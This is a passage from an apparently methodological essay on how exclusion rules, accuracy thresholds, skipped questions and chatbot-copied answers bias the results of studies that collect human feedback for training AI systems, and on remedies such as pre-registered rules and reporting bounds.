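| Metcalf and colleagues, first round | 27 of 200 pairs of clips | Most people answered "cannot tell" | 13.5% |
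| Shaheen and colleagues | Replaced people who dropped out, and excluded people who failed a comprehension check three times | Incomplete sessions or misunderstanding | 211 valid records remained |

If nothing is known about how the removed participants would have scored, the average for everyone could fall anywhere in a range as wide as the share removed. In Huang and colleagues' robot-arm study, which excluded two participants, that range for average accuracy is about eight percentage points wide. Their actual effect on the average was probably much smaller. But the reason given for excluding them, "not following instructions", could describe someone who misunderstood the buttons, chatted through the session, or had a different idea of good teaching. Readers need to know which it was to judge how the system would perform with ordinary users.

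The exclusions in Daee and colleagues' study can hardly have mattered. The researchers measured how far people's feedback reduced a program's error in predicting ratings. The error was 1.835 without feedback and 1.749 with feedback from the 23 people who used the simpler of two systems. If all three excluded people had used that system and their feedback had made no difference, the average error would have been 1.759, still a clear improvement.

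Metcalf and colleagues removed pairs of clips rather than people. They sent out 200 pairs in each round because they needed 100 usable ones. On the walking task, the crowd matched the oracle on 75 per cent of the 173 pairs kept from the first round. With the 27 discarded pairs included, the rate could be anywhere from 65 to 78 per cent. The 75 per cent figure is the right one for the reward model's training labels, because the discarded pairs weren't among them. A researcher studying how much of a robot's early behaviour people can judge should also report that the crowd couldn't judge 13.5 per cent of the pairs.

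Shaheen and colleagues assigned participants to conditions in blocks and replaced dropouts, which keeps the groups about the same size but can still leave them different. If nervous participants quit after reading that the ground is slippery, and calmer people take their places, the groups are no longer alike. Removing people who failed the comprehension check was less of a risk. Participants took the check before they read anything about the ground, so the instructions couldn't have affected who passed, and the comparison between instructions stayed fair. However, the result applies to people who understand what they are being asked, and not necessarily to everyone who might give feedback.

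### How an accuracy threshold creates agreement

Removing people for low accuracy is different from removing them for haste or misunderstanding, because accuracy is the quantity under study. If researchers remove everyone who matches the ideal teacher less than 75 per cent of the time, the average of the rest must be at least 75 per cent, however badly the full group did.

In the face-detection study, each participant saw 90 images. Honeycutt and colleagues had prepared the system's results by hand so that 72 were correct and 18 were wrong. To stay in the study, a participant had to recognise at least 54 of the correct results and 14 of the errors, so everyone who stayed was right on at least 68 of the 90 images, or 76 per cent.

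The rule removes someone who clicks "correct" every time, who would pass a 75 per cent threshold for overall accuracy by getting 80 per cent of the images right. But it also removes someone who recognises all 72 correct results and 13 of the errors, an overall accuracy of 94 per cent, while it keeps someone whose overall accuracy is 76 per cent. The average overall accuracy of the people who remain would therefore be hard to interpret.

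Honeycutt and colleagues were studying how correcting a system affects people's trust in it, not how accurate lay people are. The rule suited that purpose, because a participant who can't see the system's errors has little basis for judging it. They found that people who corrected the boxes trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, whether or not it improved. Removing only four people probably had little effect on this result. If a study removed many more, researchers would have to check whether one group lost more people than the other. For example, participants who redraw boxes may look at the images more carefully and so pass the accuracy check more often.

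Removing participants who score below a threshold can raise the average accuracy even when everyone is equally good. Suppose 100 people each have a 70 per cent chance of judging any clip correctly, and they judge 20 clips. By luck alone, about 42 of them will get at least 15 right. Researchers who keep only those 42 will report an average accuracy of about 80 per cent, but the same people would average about 70 per cent on 20 new clips. Researchers can avoid this error by using one set of clips to decide who stays and another to measure accuracy. If people differ in ability, the threshold will still raise the average, since those who are better at the task are more likely to pass.

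Careful people can also fail by chance, especially when the test has few items. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) applied the same rule in three more experiments, the first of which reused some of the 2020 data. In the other two, participants saw only nine errors and had to find seven. Someone who spots 90 per cent of errors on average would miss that target about 5 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when the target is 14 out of 18.

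The researchers removed 4 of 111 and 5 of 149 online workers, but 10 of 104 computer-science students. The students judged whether a program had correctly identified passages from history and computer-science textbooks, so they can't have failed for lack of knowledge. The online workers may have failed less often because they had already been screened for the platform's "Masters" qualification, an approval rate above 90 per cent and at least 500 completed tasks. Chance may also explain part of the difference, because the numbers are small. Because of the screening, the online workers' exclusion rate of 3 or 4 per cent is weak evidence of how often ordinary people would fail.

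A match threshold can also remove good teachers if the oracle counts some correct actions as wrong. On the small grid with two equally short routes, a person who praises every step of a flawless run matches the strict oracle only 75 per cent of the time. An 80 per cent threshold would remove her for praising a route as short as the oracle's. The people left would be those who prefer the oracle's route, and their high match rate would seem to confirm that the oracle is a good model of people.

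### Screening raters for a language model

The same difficulty affects the agreement figures for language models. Ouyang and colleagues set their soft minimum of 75 per cent agreement, but they also scored applicants' written answers to sensitive requests and tested whether applicants could flag sensitive speech, as Coyne describes. Bai and colleagues did not filter workers by agreement. They chose people mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model and banned only a few who supplied very poor data. They hoped varied data from many people would be about as useful as a smaller dataset with more checks.

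Stiennon and colleagues' contractors agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time, 14 points more than Bai and colleagues' crowd workers did. Selection may also explain part of this gap. Stiennon and colleagues kept only contractors who agreed with them often enough, so giving a new group the same training might not raise its agreement to 77 per cent.

A 75 per cent minimum can also be stricter than it sounds. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a project by Ziegler and colleagues in which freelance workers agreed with the researchers on 38 per cent of labels in a sentiment task and 46 per cent in a summary task. On a small subset of the labels, the researchers agreed with one another only 60 per cent of the time, so a 75 per cent minimum would probably have excluded some of them too.

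An agreement test does the most harm when raters are meant to represent a community's views. Suppose 40 people in 100 find a certain kind of joke offensive, but the test's designers don't. If the hiring test is made up of such jokes, it will screen out most of those 40, and it will look from the remaining labels as if hardly anyone minds. Filtering by consistency carries a similar risk, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing less consistent raters reversed some majority verdicts on harm. A developer who wants both careful raters and a range of opinions could test applicants only on questions with a clear answer, such as whether a reply contains the address the user asked for.

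### Questions that people skip

When people skip individual questions, their accuracy on the rest depends on which ones they skip. Suppose a supervisor is asked to judge 80 easy moves and 20 hard ones, and would be right on 95 per cent of the easy ones and 60 per cent of the hard ones. If she judges all 100, her accuracy is 88 per cent. If she skips half at random, it stays at about 88 per cent. If she skips all the hard ones, it rises to 95 per cent, but the agent gets no feedback on the hard moves, where it most needs help.

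Some learning methods assume that people don't avoid responding in hard cases. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) designed a robot that chooses which situations to ask about and what form of feedback to request. Their method allows for people not responding, but it assumes that the chance of a response to each form of feedback is the same at all times and in all situations, and that every response is accurate. They acknowledge that the chance may depend on the situation, and say that estimating it for each situation could be hard in practice. They tested the method only in simulation, so it hasn't been tested with people who avoid hard cases.

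It may also be unclear whether someone has skipped a question. In Daee and colleagues' study, participants moved a slider to show how likely each of 70 words was to be relevant to the rating. They could skip words they were very unsure about, and the program recorded an answer only if they moved the slider. In the simpler system, every slider started at zero, meaning "not relevant at all", so a person who left it there because they thought the word was irrelevant looked the same as a person who had skipped it.

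This could cause the exclusion rule to remove attentive participants. Someone who moved 23 sliders and left 47 alone would exceed the limit of two thirds unanswered, even if she had read every word and agreed with most of the starting positions. A separate "I agree" button would distinguish agreement from a skipped question, and a "not sure" button would show which words people found too hard.

### Answers written by AI tools

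An accuracy threshold removes careless workers but tends to keep those who paste the questions into a chatbot. Suppose a developer hires 40 people, and 10 of them copy a chatbot's answers, which match the reference 95 per cent of the time. Of the 30 who judge for themselves, 10 match the reference 80 per cent of the time and 20 match it 65 per cent of the time.

| | Before a 75% threshold | After a 75% threshold |
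|---|---|---|
| People who judge for themselves | 30 | 10 |
| People who copy a chatbot | 10 | 10 |
| Average match rate | 76% | 88% |

Workers who judge for themselves average 70 per cent, so the threshold moves the reported figure further from lay people's real accuracy. It also raises the chatbot's share of the labels from a quarter to a half. The effect would be stronger on very hard questions such as those in GPQA, where leading models do far better than skilled non-experts. A supposed lay worker who passes a 75 per cent threshold on such questions has quite possibly used a model. If the reference is also a language model, the match rate may then mostly measure how similar the two models are.

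Daee and colleagues' experiment shows a milder version of this influence, in which people saw a machine's answers but still gave their own. In the second of their two systems, each slider started at the program's estimate of the word's relevance. Participants' answers correlated at 0.46 with those estimates, compared with 0.33 when the sliders started at zero. Ten of the 22 people who used the second system said they hadn't considered the estimates much.

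The researchers then tried to separate what people knew from what the machine had told them. They assumed that each person had combined the machine's estimate with their own knowledge by the rules of probability. In terms of odds (the probability that a word is relevant divided by the probability that it isn't), the person's own contribution is

odds the person gave / odds the machine showed

For the word "best", the machine showed 0.89 and people answered 0.90 on average. The ratio of the odds is 9 / 8.1, or about 1.1, so people added almost no new evidence. For "recommend", the machine showed 0.16 and people answered 0.74. That ratio is about 15, which counts as strong new evidence. Using only people's own contribution reduced the average prediction error from 1.744 to 1.705 and improved predictions for every participant.

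A worker who copies a machine's answer exactly has a ratio of 1, however accurate the answer is. The label adds no human knowledge, and the developer could have got it directly from the machine for less money. But the correction requires knowing which answer the worker saw, which a developer can't know when workers consult a chatbot in another window.

Other checks are possible but imperfect. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that researchers record response times and mouse movements, which might reveal a worker who keeps leaving the page. A developer could also include questions that popular chatbots get wrong in distinctive ways, and look for workers who give several of the same wrong answers. People sometimes make these mistakes on their own, so a match would justify a closer look but not automatic removal. Developers could also ask workers afterwards whether they used a tool, and promise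 to pay them either way, which removes one reason to lie.

### Remedies

Researchers can prevent some of these problems by fixing their exclusion rules before they see the results. In the example of the forty people, suppose the ten had stayed to the end but averaged 50 per cent. The study's result would be 76 per cent with them and 85 per cent without. Researchers who choose the rule afterwards can pick the figure they prefer, perhaps without realising it. A rule fixed in advance should name the measure, the threshold and the stage at which it applies, and say whether dropouts will be replaced.

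Researchers should also report results with and without the excluded participants, which takes little work because they still have the data. If the two results are close, readers can ignore the exclusions. If they differ, the result with the excluded participants is the better guide to an unfiltered crowd, and the result without them is the better guide to people who meet the standard.

Researchers should also state how many people each analysis covers. In the student experiment that Honeycutt and colleagues published in 2026, they kept 94 of 104 participants, but not every test matches that number. The result of each test includes a figure that, with three groups, equals the number of participants minus three. This figure implies 94 participants for the test of perceived accuracy, 90 for the test of how relevant people found the program's explanations, and 104 for the test of trust. The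 four people missing from the relevance test may have left some questions blank. The trust test may have included the excluded students by accident, or its figure may be a misprint. That test found no significant difference between the groups, so the conclusion probably doesn't depend on it.

Researchers can't put back a full set of answers for people who left before the end, so they should give bounds. The bounds may be too wide to show whether participants teach well. With a quarter of the participants missing, a range from 64 to 89 per cent covers both a poor teacher and a good one. Readers can still see from such a range that the sample can't support a claim as precise as "85 per cent", and that keeping more people in the next study would help more than adding questions for those who stay.

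Finally, researchers should report who left, when and why. For a study like the example, this could be one sentence: "Of 60 applicants, 20 failed the screening test and 40 started; 6 stopped during the instructions, 4 stopped during the task, and 30 finished." If people stop during the instructions, the instructions may be the problem, while people who stop late may be tired or bored. A short exit question, such as whether the task was confusing, dull or badly paid, would help identify the reason. Kaufmann and colleagues observed that many papers on learning from human feedback don't even say whom they asked.
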